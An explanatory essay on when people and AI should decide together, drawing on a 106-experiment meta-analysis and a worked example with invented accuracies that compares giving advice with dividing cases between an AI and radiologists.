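In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The losses were in decision tasks, and people and AI together did better in tasks that involved creating something. Combining the two tended to improve results when people were better than the AI at the task, and to worsen them when the AI was better.

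A likely reason is that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to follow advice about it. If so, joint decisions should become less attractive as AI overtakes people at more tasks. But the experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and the comparison is demanding. People with AI usually did better than people without it, which may be enough for a hospital that doesn't intend to let the AI decide alone.

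Dividing the cases can work even when people are bad at judging advice, because it doesn't ask them to. Instead, the system has to recognise which cases the AI handles well. Take 100 cases with these invented accuracies:

| | 80 clear cases | 20 doubtful cases | All 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 98% | 60% | 90.4% |
| Person alone | 90% | 75% | 87.0% |
| Person with the AI's advice | 96% | 72% | 91.2% |
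| AI decides clear cases, person decides doubtful ones | 98% | 75% | 93.4% |

Division gives the highest accuracy and leaves the person only a fifth of the cases. Each doubtful case sent to the AI by mistake reduces the number of right answers by 0.15 on average, so the joint decision would be better only if about 15 of the 20 doubtful cases were missorted. However, if people could use the AI's advice well enough to reach 85% accuracy on the doubtful cases, the best design would be to let the AI decide the clear cases and advise people on the rest.

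More recent evidence, including Agarwal and colleagues' calculations for chest X-rays and the results of the Swedish screening trial, mostly favours some division of the work. The trial divided the work less drastically, since a radiologist still read every mammogram. It also combined division with advice, so it isn't a clean comparison of the two.

Dividing cases between people and the AI is a poor choice when an unreviewed error could do serious and irreversible harm, or when people often know something that the AI doesn't. People who see only doubtful cases also get no practice on ordinary ones, and may forget what a normal case looks like. A hospital could send radiologists a random sample of the clear cases without telling them which ones they were. This would keep them in practice and show how often the AI was wrong when it worked alone.
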